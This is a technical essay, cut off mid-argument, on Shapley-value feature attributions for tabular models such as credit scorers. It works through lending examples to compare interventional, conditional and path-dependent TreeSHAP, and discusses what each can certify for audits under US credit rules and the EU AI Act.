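# Can feature attribution methods certify what a learned model relies on?

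## Shapley attributions and what an audit asks of them

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining the output of a predictive model. For a single prediction, such as a loan applicant's credit score, they give each input a number meant to express how much it contributed. They matter most where a model is too complicated for anyone to follow directly and somebody has to answer for its decisions, as in lending and medicine.

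A model is a function *f* that takes a list of features, which are input variables such as income or existing debt, and returns a number. An attribution is a score for one feature, either for a single prediction or averaged over many. The best-known attributions use a rule from cooperative game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought the rule into wide use in machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

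### The Shapley value, worked for two features

Start with no features known and reveal them one at a time, in some order. Each time, note how far the expected output of the model moves. The Shapley value of a feature is its average movement over all possible orders:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features and *S* is a set of features revealed before feature *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The value function *v* is the rule that sets the output's value when only the features in *S* are known. With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half.

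Suppose a lender's model takes two features, income and existing debt, each either low or high, and returns a score out of 100. High income with low debt scores 90, high income with high debt 50, low income with low debt 30, and low income with high debt 10. The lender holds records of ten past applicants. Four had low income and high debt, four had high income and low debt, one was low on both and one was high on both. Their average score is 48. A new applicant with low income and high debt scores 10, and the lender refuses the loan. How much of the 38-point shortfall should be attributed to income, and how much to debt?

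The value is the average output, 48, when neither feature is known, and 10 when both are. It is harder to define when only one is known. For low income alone, one option is to draw the missing debt figure at random from the ten records. Half of those applicants had high debt, so the value is halfway between 10 and 30, which is 20. The same procedure for high debt alone gives 30, halfway between 10 and 50. Income then moves the output by 20 − 48 = −28 when it comes first and by 10 − 30 = −20 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −24. Debt's is the average of −18 and −10, which is −14.

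But four of the five low-income applicants in the records had high debt. If we know only that an applicant's income is low, we should expect high debt too, so the value of low income alone becomes four fifths of 10 plus one fifth of 30, or 14. By the same reasoning, high debt alone has a value of 18. Income now gets −21 and debt gets −17, even though the model, the applicant and the records are the same as before.

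The first calculation is an interventional attribution (also "marginal"), which fills in unknown features from a sample called the background data and ignores their link to the known ones. The second is a conditional attribution (also "observational"), which averages unknown features over what is likely given the known ones. In symbols, for an applicant *x* and a randomly drawn applicant *X*, the two value functions are

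$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside *S*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, point out that the two agree only when the features are independent of one another. Features in credit data rarely are.

### Trees, and a third value function

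A third choice exists for models made of decision trees. At each node, a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a gradient-boosted model, adds up or averages the outputs of many trees. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), from the research group of the US lender Discover Financial Services, notes that such ensembles are widely used in financial services and healthcare because they perform very well on tabular data.

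The lender's model can be written as a tree that tests income first and debt second. Tree software usually also stores the number of training examples that passed through each node. If the ten past applicants were the training data, the tree records ten at the top, five on each side of the income test, and four and one on the two sides of each debt test. Erasing these counts would not change any of the model's outputs.

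The path-dependent TreeSHAP algorithm follows both branches wherever a tree tests an unknown feature, and weights them by the training counts. When only low income is known, it follows the low-income branch and weights the two leaves there four to one, which gives 14. When only high debt is known, it weights the two branches of the income test five to five, which gives 30.

| Value function | Low income alone | High debt alone | Score for income | Score for debt |
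|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 20 | 30 | −24 | −14 |
| Conditional | 14 | 18 | −21 | −17 |
| Path-dependent (income tested first) | 14 | 30 | −27 | −11 |

In this tree the path-dependent rule agrees with the conditional one about income and with the interventional one about debt.

The formula is also hard to compute for models with many features, because it runs over every subset of them, and thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Interventional scores take less computation when the model is a sum of trees. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so software can score each tree separately, and a tree that never tests a feature adds nothing to that feature's interventional score. Filom and colleagues show that the amount of computation then grows with the number of distinct features per tree. In CatBoost, a popular boosting library, that number cannot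 exceed the tree's depth, which is rarely above 15.

### Three properties

Advocates of Shapley values usually defend them by their mathematical properties, and three of these matter for audits.

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. All three rows of the table satisfy it, since each pair of scores sums to −38. This is a reassuring check on the arithmetic, but it cannot help anyone choose among the rows.

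The null-player property means that a feature which never changes the value function *v* gets a score of zero, but an auditor wants to know about the model *f*. A feature that the model ignores never changes *v* under the interventional rule, so it scores zero. Under the conditional rule it may still change *v*, because it shifts expectations about the other features. A zero score also doesn't prove that a feature never changes *v*. A Shapley value averages changes that can have opposite signs, so a feature that raises *v* when added in one order and lowers it in another can score zero.

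Implementation invariance means that two models with the same output on every input get the same attributions. Interventional and conditional scores have this property when the data are fixed, because they depend only on the model's outputs and the data. Path-dependent scores lack it because they use counts stored in the tree, which depend on how the tree was built.

### What "relies on" can mean

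An auditor who asks whether a model relies on age could mean several things, and the answers can differ for the same model.

The weakest reading is functional dependence, which means that some two inputs that differ only in a feature get different outputs, even if those inputs never occur in practice. For example, a credit model might use age only for applicants who report more years of employment than they have been alive. The model depends on age in this sense, though age never affects its output for a truthful applicant. A stricter reading counts only inputs that really occur. Most people who worry about discrimination have this reading in mind, but it makes the answer depend on a population as well as on the model, and populations change.

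Sensitivity near one input is narrower still, since it concerns only whether a small change to this applicant's figures would change their score. A tree model can rely on a feature and show no such sensitivity to it, because the model's output is flat between thresholds. If a tree tests income only at 30,000, a small raise or cut has no effect on the score of an applicant who earns 40,000, even though income may have decided the case.

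A feature can also carry information about the output, meaning that knowing it helps an outsider predict the output, whether or not the model receives it. Among the ten applicants above, learning that someone's income is low raises the chance that their debt is high from 50% to 80%, so income carries considerable information about the output of a model that uses only debt. Conversely, a model can depend on a feature that carries no information by itself. If a model returns "yes" when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, its output depends on both coins, but knowing the result of only one leaves the chance of "yes" at 50%.

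None of these readings describes cause and effect in the applicant's life. A raise might help someone pay down debt, and the score would then change because of both the higher income and the lower debt. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. Those associations can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, and users seldom state these assumptions.

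### Three claims, and what it takes to certify one

Most audit findings about features are one of three kinds of claim. An exclusion claim is that a model does not use a given feature. A use claim is that it does. A ranking claim is that the model relies on one feature more than on another.

Certifying a claim means bounding how often the conclusion is wrong. Suppose an auditor declares age unused whenever its average score is below 0.1. This rule certifies exclusion at the 5% level if, for every model the auditor might face, it wrongly clears the model in at most 5% of random samples of records. Success on the dozen models its inventor tried does not establish that bound for another vendor's model. And if two possible models produce identical scores but only one uses age, no rule based only on the scores can have an error rate below 50% on both.

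The three claims are not equally hard to establish. One pair of inputs is enough to prove functional dependence on age, if they differ only in age and the model gives them different outputs. Exclusion requires that no such pair changes the output, and an auditor who can only query the model cannot test them all, though one who can inspect the code may find that age is not among the inputs. Ranking is difficult because it requires a scale for comparing how much the model relies on each feature. In the lending example, all three value functions put income ahead of debt, but the gap is 10 points under the interventional rule, 4 under the conditional and 16 under the path-dependent. With slightly different numbers, the order could reverse. Disagreement also occurs beyond toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which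 the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

An auditor might take a Shapley score of zero to mean that the model doesn't use a feature, any other score to mean that it does, and a larger score to mean that the feature ranks higher. Whether these inferences are reliable has legal consequences in at least two jurisdictions.

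### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires US lenders to give people the specific reasons for refusing them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the Act, and publishes an official interpretation of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", which amounts to a use claim about each factor. The lender must disclose all the principal reasons, which requires ranking the factors. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons, but it says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

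The CFPB prescribes no single method for choosing the reasons. It accepts choosing the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. This suits a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. There, the shortfall on a factor is exactly its interventional Shapley value, with all applicants as background data, because the points for every other factor cancel in each difference. Another accepted method compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. This changes the background data for the Shapley values and can change which factor ranks first. Once features interact, as income and debt do in the example above, no factor has points of its own, so the lender needs another way to measure each factor's contribution. Filom and colleagues cite the duty to give reasons as a motivation for computing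 attributions.

Lenders now have less federal guidance on complex models. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders must give specific reasons for their decisions even when those decisions come from complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered how to use the bureau's sample forms to give those reasons. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but its notice in the Federal Register (2025) called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". As of early December 2026, the CFPB's *Recent updates* page lists no replacement. The duty to give specific reasons remains in force because it never depended on the circulars.

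A larger change to the discrimination rules came in April 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that was neutral on its face but harmed a protected group. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the audit office of Congress, does not list the notices of refusal among the provisions that the rule amends. The new official comment, reproduced in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, still forbids neutral criteria intentionally designed or applied as proxies for protected characteristics. This makes exclusion claims more important and harder to state. A model without race among its inputs trivially passes the test of functional dependence. Whether postcode stands in for race depends on the information that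 postcode carries about race, and no property of *f* can show what its designer intended. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. Advocacy groups have sued to overturn them, but according to the National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor* the court did not suspend the rule in the meantime.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. High-risk uses include assessing loan applications, as Euronews (2025) noted when the European Commission first proposed delaying the rules.

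That delay became law in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety law. A system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps its 2027 model largely unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 13 for years.

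Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the omnibus did not amend it. Under the amended Article 113, which sets the timetable, it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, the right it grants applies to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is debatable what an applicant can demand before then.

The Act does not name Shapley values or any other attribution method as a way to comply. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine that explanations of single predictions, including SHAP scores, could satisfy the Act in their current form. They argue that an explanation has to be grounded in the decision function, and that it should be possible, at least in principle, to verify or contest it.

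## The case for interventional attributions

If an explanation has to be grounded in the decision function, an obvious approach is to run the function on altered inputs and record its outputs. Interventional attributions work this way. An auditor averages the model's output over hybrid inputs, each of which combines the applicant's values for the known features *S* with one background row's values for the rest:

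$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\big(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

Here *x* is the applicant, $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(m)}$ are the *m* background rows, and $\bar S$ is again the set of features outside *S*. Each hybrid takes all its missing values from a single row, which preserves the dependence among those values and breaks only their dependence on the known features.

Some questions about a function can be answered only by breaking the dependence between its inputs, even though the resulting hybrids can be absurd, which is the main complaint of those who prefer conditional attributions. Suppose a lender's file lists each applicant's income in two columns that always agree, and the model reads only one of them. On real records, its outputs would be the same if it read the other. An auditor who can only query the model has to enter different numbers in the two columns to find out which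 one it reads, and no real applicant's file looks like that. A commenter who writes as an author of the original SHAP paper makes this point in *TreeSHAP is not exact*, a discussion thread on GitHub.

### Setting an input and observing it

The best-known defence of breaking the link between features is causal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an applicant's actual income from the number in the model's income field. Actual incomes and debts have complicated causes, but the model computes its output from the fields, so we can know that the fields cause the output without a theory of why people borrow.

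Judea Pearl's notation for causal questions writes do(*X* = *x*) for setting a variable from outside, as opposed to observing its value. Anyone who observes that an applicant's income is low should also raise their estimate of the applicant's debt. Typing a low income into the field leaves the debt field as it was. For the output *Y* of a model, Janzing and colleagues therefore obtain

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

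which is the interventional value function. In the lending example, setting income to "low" gives an expected score of 20, while observing a low income gives 14.

Their simplest example has two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. For an input of (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional attribution splits this equally between the features, giving the ignored one 0.25, while interventional attribution gives it zero.

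Janzing and colleagues criticized the theory behind SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had defined the value function conditionally, then computed the interventional one as an approximation that holds when features are independent. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional function was the correct definition. They worried that other researchers would make SHAP worse by approximating the conditional function more closely. According to the GitHub thread, the SHAP package now uses the interventional function by default.

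Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these support the case less than their argument does. They scored linear models on simulated data and on smartphone motion data, and took each feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the mean. Interventional scores came closer to these values than conditional ones did. But for a linear model, the interventional score equals that quantity apart from sampling error, so the result was almost guaranteed.

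### Being true to the model

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, defends the interventional rule for a narrower purpose. It argues that the right choice depends on what the user wants to know. A biologist looking for the genes behind a disease cares about the data, and may do better with conditional scores. The interventional rule suits an applicant who was refused by a model and wants to know about that model.

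To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the population mean, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the model's predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum, and setting a feature to its mean removes exactly its interventional score. Still, an applicant might reasonably ask which entries on the form moved the result, and the test addresses that question.

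Another of their models is more informative for an audit. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features in a US health survey of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. They then used both methods to score the four features and body mass index. The interventional score for body mass index was zero, but the conditional score was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with waist circumference and other features that the model did use.

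### What a nonzero score proves

Substituting the interventional value function into the Shapley formula gives

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\;\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,\Big[f\big(a_{S,k}\big) - f\big(b_{S,k}\big)\Big],$$

where $w_S$ is the weight that the Shapley formula gives to *S*. The hybrid $a_{S,k}$ takes the features in *S* and feature *i* from the applicant, and everything else from background row *k*. The hybrid $b_{S,k}$ is the same except that feature *i* also comes from the background row. So the two inputs in each bracket differ in feature *i* at most.

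Implementation invariance follows because the formula depends on the model only through its outputs. If two models return the same output on every input, they get the same scores, provided that the auditor uses the same background data for both. A vendor therefore cannot change the scores by rearranging a tree or rewriting it in another language.

The null-player property also carries over to the model. If *f* ignores feature *i*, the two outputs in every bracket are equal, so every bracket and the score are exactly zero. Features that the model ignores also have no effect on the scores of the others, as Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove for Shapley values in general in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*. A vendor could therefore add a hundred unused columns to the input list without changing the score for age. Conditional scores do not have this property. When Chen and colleagues added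 body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features to be scored, the scores of the features in the model shrank.

For an auditor, the most useful consequence comes from reading the null-player proof backwards. If the score is not zero, at least one bracket is not zero. That bracket contains two inputs that differ only in feature *i* and get different outputs, which is the definition of functional dependence. **An exactly computed nonzero interventional score therefore proves a use claim.**

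The proof also gives a minimum size for the effect. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the score is a weighted average of the brackets, and some bracket must be at least as large as the score in absolute value. In the lending example, income's score of −24 therefore guarantees that some change to income alone moves the output by at least 24 points. Changing income from high to low lowers the output by 40 points if the applicant's debt is high and by 60 if it is low.

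For any model, an auditor who takes a nonzero interventional score to mean that the model uses the feature is never wrong, even with a single row of background data. A small sample may give a poor estimate of the score that the whole population would produce, but it cannot produce a nonzero score for a feature that the model ignores.

However, the rule establishes only the weakest reading of "relies on", because the two inputs may describe people who don't exist. The converse also fails, since a feature that the model uses can still score zero. A score of 10⁻¹⁵ may be only rounding error, so a careful auditor would keep the pair of inputs that produced the largest bracket and publish it with the score. Anyone with access to the model could then check the claim with two queries.

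### Estimates that lose the guarantee

The proof requires exact scores, but with many features the Shapley formula has too many terms to evaluate directly. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method from the original SHAP paper, instead uses the fact that the Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem. The problem is to find one number per feature so that, for every set *S*, the numbers for its members add up as nearly as possible to *v*(*S*) − *v*(∅), with the total for all features fixed by completeness. KernelSHAP solves this problem for a sample of the sets.

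Estimating scores from a sample of feature sets can give a large score to a feature the model ignores and zero to one it uses. Suppose a model multiplies its first two features and ignores the third. The applicant is (1, 1, 1) and the only background row is (0, 0, 0), so the exact scores are ½, ½ and 0. Now suppose the sample contains only the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. All of them have value zero, because each leaves one factor at zero, but the three scores must still sum to 1. With equal weights, which the method prescribes here, the best fit is 0 for the first feature, ½ for the second and ½ for the third.

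Sampling is unnecessary with three features, since there are only six sets to evaluate besides the empty and the full one, but it is unavoidable with thirty. The error arises because the first two features interact. If *v* were a sum of one term per feature, the fit would recover those terms exactly from any sample of sets large enough to determine them, but such tools are least necessary for models without interactions.

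Other sampling methods do keep the guarantee. An auditor can draw random orders of the features, reveal the features one at a time, and average the actual changes in output. If the outputs before and after each reveal are computed with the same background rows, an ignored feature contributes zero however few orders the auditor draws. So an auditor who wants to show that a model uses a feature has good reason to prefer this method to KernelSHAP, or to confirm KernelSHAP's findings with a pair of inputs.

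Approximation raises a separate problem. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that practitioners sometimes train a tree ensemble to mimic a black-box system and then apply TreeSHAP to the mimic. A nonzero score then proves that the mimic uses the feature, but not that the original does. For neural networks, the fast method DeepSHAP is exact only for certain simple architectures and a heuristic for the rest, according to Sarpong and Commey, so audits of complex networks need proven bounds on the scores instead.

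### The linear case

Linear models show what the size of a score means. Let *f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ β<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>. Swapping feature *i* from the background value to the applicant's value changes the output by β<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>i</sub>), whatever the other features are. Averaging over the background rows gives

$$\varphi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean in the background data.

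Suppose a lender's score is 40, plus one point for each thousand of income, minus two points for each thousand of debt. An applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 15,000 scores 40. If applicants on average earn 50,000 and owe 10,000, income gets an attribution of −20 and debt gets −10. Income gets the larger attribution, even though each thousand of debt changes the score twice as much, because this applicant's income is much further from the average than their debt is.

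Some researchers regard this behaviour as a defect. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, in which a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2. The model treats the features identically, but if the first is 2 for 90% of people and the second is 2 for only 10%, an applicant with 2 on both gets an attribution of 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Janzing and colleagues find this sensible, because the rarer value explains more of the applicant's difference from the average. They are right about what the score measures, so a ranking based on it describes how one person differs from a chosen group. An auditor who reports that ranking as a general fact about the model is making a different claim.

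### Interventional TreeSHAP

For tree ensembles, exact scores are affordable. Interventional TreeSHAP compares the applicant with one background row at a time and scores one tree at a time. Laberge and Pequignot, who supplied a detailed proof that the algorithm is correct, describe it as a walk down the tree by two inputs together. At each node there are three possibilities:

- The applicant and the background row go the same way. The algorithm follows them and records nothing.
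- They part, and the path has no record of this feature yet. The algorithm explores both branches. On the applicant's branch it records that the feature's value comes from the applicant, and on the other branch that it comes from the background row.
- They part on a feature that the path has already recorded. The algorithm follows whichever of the two supplied its value, because a hybrid cannot take one feature from both.

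Each leaf reached in this way corresponds to exactly one choice of sources for the recorded features. Let the leaf's value be *c*, with *p* features from the applicant and *q* from the background row. The output is *c* only when all *p* applicant features are known and none of the *q* others are. Revealing the last of the *p* features gains *c*, and revealing any of the *q* features after that loses it again. Counting the orders in which this happens gives each of the *p* features a score of

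$$+c\,\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}\quad\text{and each of the } q \text{ features a score of}\quad -c\,\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}.$$

This shortcut removes the sum over all subsets. The algorithm adds up the leaves to get the score for one tree and one row, then adds over the trees and averages over the rows.

In the lending tree, take the refused applicant with low income and high debt, and a background row with high income and low debt. The two part at every test, so the algorithm visits all four leaves. The leaf worth 10 takes both features from the applicant and gives each +5. The leaf worth 30 takes only income from the applicant, and gives income +15 and debt −15. The leaf worth 50 does the reverse, with −25 for income and +25 for debt. The leaf worth 90 takes neither and gives each −45. The totals are −50 for income and −30 for debt, which account for the whole difference between 10 and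 90. The other background applicants give smaller scores:

| Background applicant | Number in the records | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 4 | −50 | −30 |
| Low income, high debt | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income, low debt | 1 | 0 | −20 |
| High income, high debt | 1 | −40 | 0 |
| Average over all ten | | −24 | −14 |

The time to explain one prediction is proportional to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the background rows. An ensemble of 500 trees with 64 leaves each and 1,000 background rows needs up to 32 million leaf visits per applicant. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) reports that computation in the SHAP package grows with the number of explained predictions multiplied by the number of background rows, whereas in some newer algorithms it grows only with their sum. For 10,000 applicants and 10,000 background rows, the product is 100 million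 and the sum is 20,000.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that interventional scores for trees can be computed in polynomial time, even when a fairly rich statistical model describes the data. It also shows that computing exact conditional scores is intractable even for a single decision tree, unless P = NP.

### How many background rows

The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, and the experiments in the paper that introduced the interventional algorithm used 200, according to Filom and colleagues. They consider a few hundred rows too few and used between 1,000 and 20,000 in their own tests. The variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of rows, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rows.

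A use claim needs no minimum sample, as proved above, but a ranking claim needs enough rows to tell which of two scores is higher. In the table, the gap between income and debt averages 10 points and varies from row to row with a standard deviation of about 16. A random sample of 100 rows from a large population with the same mix would estimate the gap with a typical error of 1.6 points, so the ranking is reliable. If the gap were only 1 point with the same spread, the auditor would need more than 1,000 rows for the gap to be even twice the typical error.

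CatBoost models allow an exact method without this trade-off. Their trees are symmetric, meaning every node on a level tests the same feature against the same threshold. The leaves therefore form a complete grid, and Filom and colleagues show that the only information about the data the interventional formula requires is the share of training examples in each leaf. The lending tree is symmetric, so its leaf counts are enough to reproduce the scores of −24 and −14.

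The method computes scores for every leaf of every tree once and stores them in tables. Explaining an applicant then requires only looking up one leaf per tree. The result equals what interventional TreeSHAP would give with the entire training set as background, which was 100,000 rows in one test. Deeper trees make the tables slower to build, and a change in the population requires new leaf shares and new tables. Trees from other libraries, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, are often asymmetric. Software can rewrite them in symmetric form, but the original tree does not always store the shares required for the new leaves.

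### Which background

Using more rows reduces sampling error, but the attributions still depend on which population the rows come from. For the linear lender above, the comparison with all applicants gave income −20 and debt −10. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with people who scored just above the pass mark, who earn 36,000 and owe 7,000 on average. Income now gets −6 and debt gets −16, so the order reverses even though the model and the applicant are unchanged. The CFPB accepts both comparisons as ways to select the reasons for a refusal.

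The choice of comparison group can even hide a feature's influence. In the table, the refused applicant's income gets an attribution of zero against every low-income row, because swapping one low income for another changes nothing. A lender who used only low-income applicants as background would report that income played no part in the refusal, although this applicant would have scored 40 points more with a high income. Computing the attributions exactly over a million such rows would give the same result. An auditor who ranks features therefore has to name the comparison group and justify it on non-mathematical grounds, such as what the law asks or what the applicant wants to know. If several groups are defensible, the auditor can compute the attributions for each and report a ranking only if it holds in all of them.

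## The case for conditional attributions

Every interventional score is an average over hybrid inputs, and a model's output on a hybrid may never affect anyone. A hybrid with one person's age and another person's employment record can easily describe someone who has worked for more years than they have been alive. Age can therefore get a nonzero interventional score in the credit model that uses it only in that impossible case, even though age makes no difference to any truthful applicant.

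Advocates of conditional attributions therefore hold that a model should be judged only on inputs that can occur. Developers train and test a model on real records, so nobody has checked what it does with a 25-year-old who has worked for forty years. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. The "data manifold" is the set of realistic inputs, which is usually only a small part of all possible inputs. Advocates also argue that if two models give every real applicant the same score, it seems odd to explain their decisions differently.

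### Averaging over likely values

Written as a sum over the possible values *z* of the unknown features, the conditional value function is

$$v(S) = \sum_{z} f(x_S, z)\; P\big(X_{\bar S} = z \mid X_S = x_S\big),$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous features. The interventional rule uses the same sum with the condition after the bar removed. So a combination that never occurs together with $x_S$ has zero weight under the conditional rule, but can have a large weight under the interventional one.

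An auditor has to estimate the probabilities in this formula from records, which is difficult. The lending example used the simplest estimate, averaging the model's output over the records that match the applicant on the known features. This works for two features with two values each but fails when values are unique. If no other applicant has exactly this income or this debt, the only matching record is the applicant's own, and *v*(*S*) equals *f*(*x*) for every set except the empty one. The first feature revealed then gets all the credit in every order, so all features get the same score whatever the model does.

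One remedy is to relax the matching. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses the training records closest to the applicant, measuring distance only on the known features. Another is to assume a family of distributions, such as the normal, and calculate the conditional averages from its formulas. A third is to train a generative model that fills in the unknown features with plausible values.

Frye and colleagues got their best results by training a second model, a surrogate, to predict the first model's output from records with some entries blank. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional average, so a well-trained surrogate returns *v*(*S*) without estimating probabilities. On a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, where matching is feasible, the surrogate's mean squared error was 0.0441, and the lowest achievable was 0.0436. The error was 0.0536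 for their generative model and 0.0634 for filling in blanks the interventional way.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that, on a finite set of records, the surrogate with the lowest possible training error reproduces exact matching, with all its faults. A surrogate is useful only because something, such as a penalty on complexity, stops it from fitting the records perfectly.

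The best way to estimate conditional Shapley values depends on what the auditor knows about the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends assuming a parametric distribution when it is almost correct, and otherwise using either a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model under study. Regressions take longer to train than sampling methods but are then faster to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied TabPFN, a network pre-trained on synthetic tables. TabPFN often beat earlier methods when it fitted a separate regression for each feature set, especially when the model under study was smooth. It did worse as a single surrogate for all sets, probably because its pre-training tables rarely had whole columns missing.

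Two competent auditors with the same model and records can report different conditional scores because they chose different estimators. Reporting a margin of error only partly solves this. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives confidence intervals for a population-level conditional importance score. In simulations with 500 records, the 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should when features were independent. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for those two contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time, and larger samples did not fix the problem.

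### Tests against unrealistic inputs

Frye and colleagues looked for cases in which hybrids lead to plainly wrong explanations. In one, they generated 10,000 records with twenty features each. In 99% of the records, all twenty features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector built from random trees, separated the two groups perfectly. The outliers are odd because their first five features disagree with the other fifteen, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five largest scores.

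By this standard, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when the readings had almost no noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The interventional errors arise because a hybrid of a "0" record and a "1" record contains readings of both values, so it looks like an outlier whatever its first five features are. The detector flags it before the features that matter have been revealed, which leaves little credit for those features.

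This is good evidence that conditional scores are better at finding what is unusual about a record, but weaker evidence about what the detector relies on. The detector does flag those hybrids, and the interventional scores accurately reflect that behaviour.

In a second test, a neural network classified abalone, a type of shellfish, as younger or older than the median age. It used eight physical measurements, mostly correlated lengths and weights. Frye and colleagues averaged the Shapley values for the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. These averages sum to the network's accuracy above a baseline, so each one should be a feature's share of that accuracy. The interventional rule gave one measurement a large negative share, as if the network would do better without it, while the conditional shares were all positive. The hybrids in this test were animals with the length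 of a large abalone and the weight of a small one, and they distorted a quantity meant to describe performance on real animals.

On images of handwritten digits, conditional scores traced the pen strokes more clearly than interventional ones. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the correct scores for an image, and scores that trace the strokes clearly can still be wrong.

Their survey of drug use shows what conditional scores measure. A random forest predicted whether a person had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. Frye and colleagues then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results closely matched the conditional scores of the single original forest. (Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which was meant to approximate conditional scores for trees, came out closer to the interventional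 ones.)

The match has a mathematical explanation. If a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the conditional value of *S* is the probability of the outcome given $x_S$, which doesn't depend on the model. This suits a biologist looking for disease genes, but an auditor has cause to worry, because as a model improves, its conditional scores describe more about the population and less about anything particular to that model.

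### Models that real records cannot tell apart

Return to the lender whose file lists each applicant's income in two columns that always agree, and let the model be a weighted average of the two:

$$f_a(x) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2.$$

Because the columns agree, the output equals the applicant's income for every value of *a*, so no test on real records can distinguish *a* = 0.9 from *a* = 0.1. Suppose the average income is 50,000 and an applicant earns 30,000, leaving a shortfall of 20,000 to explain.

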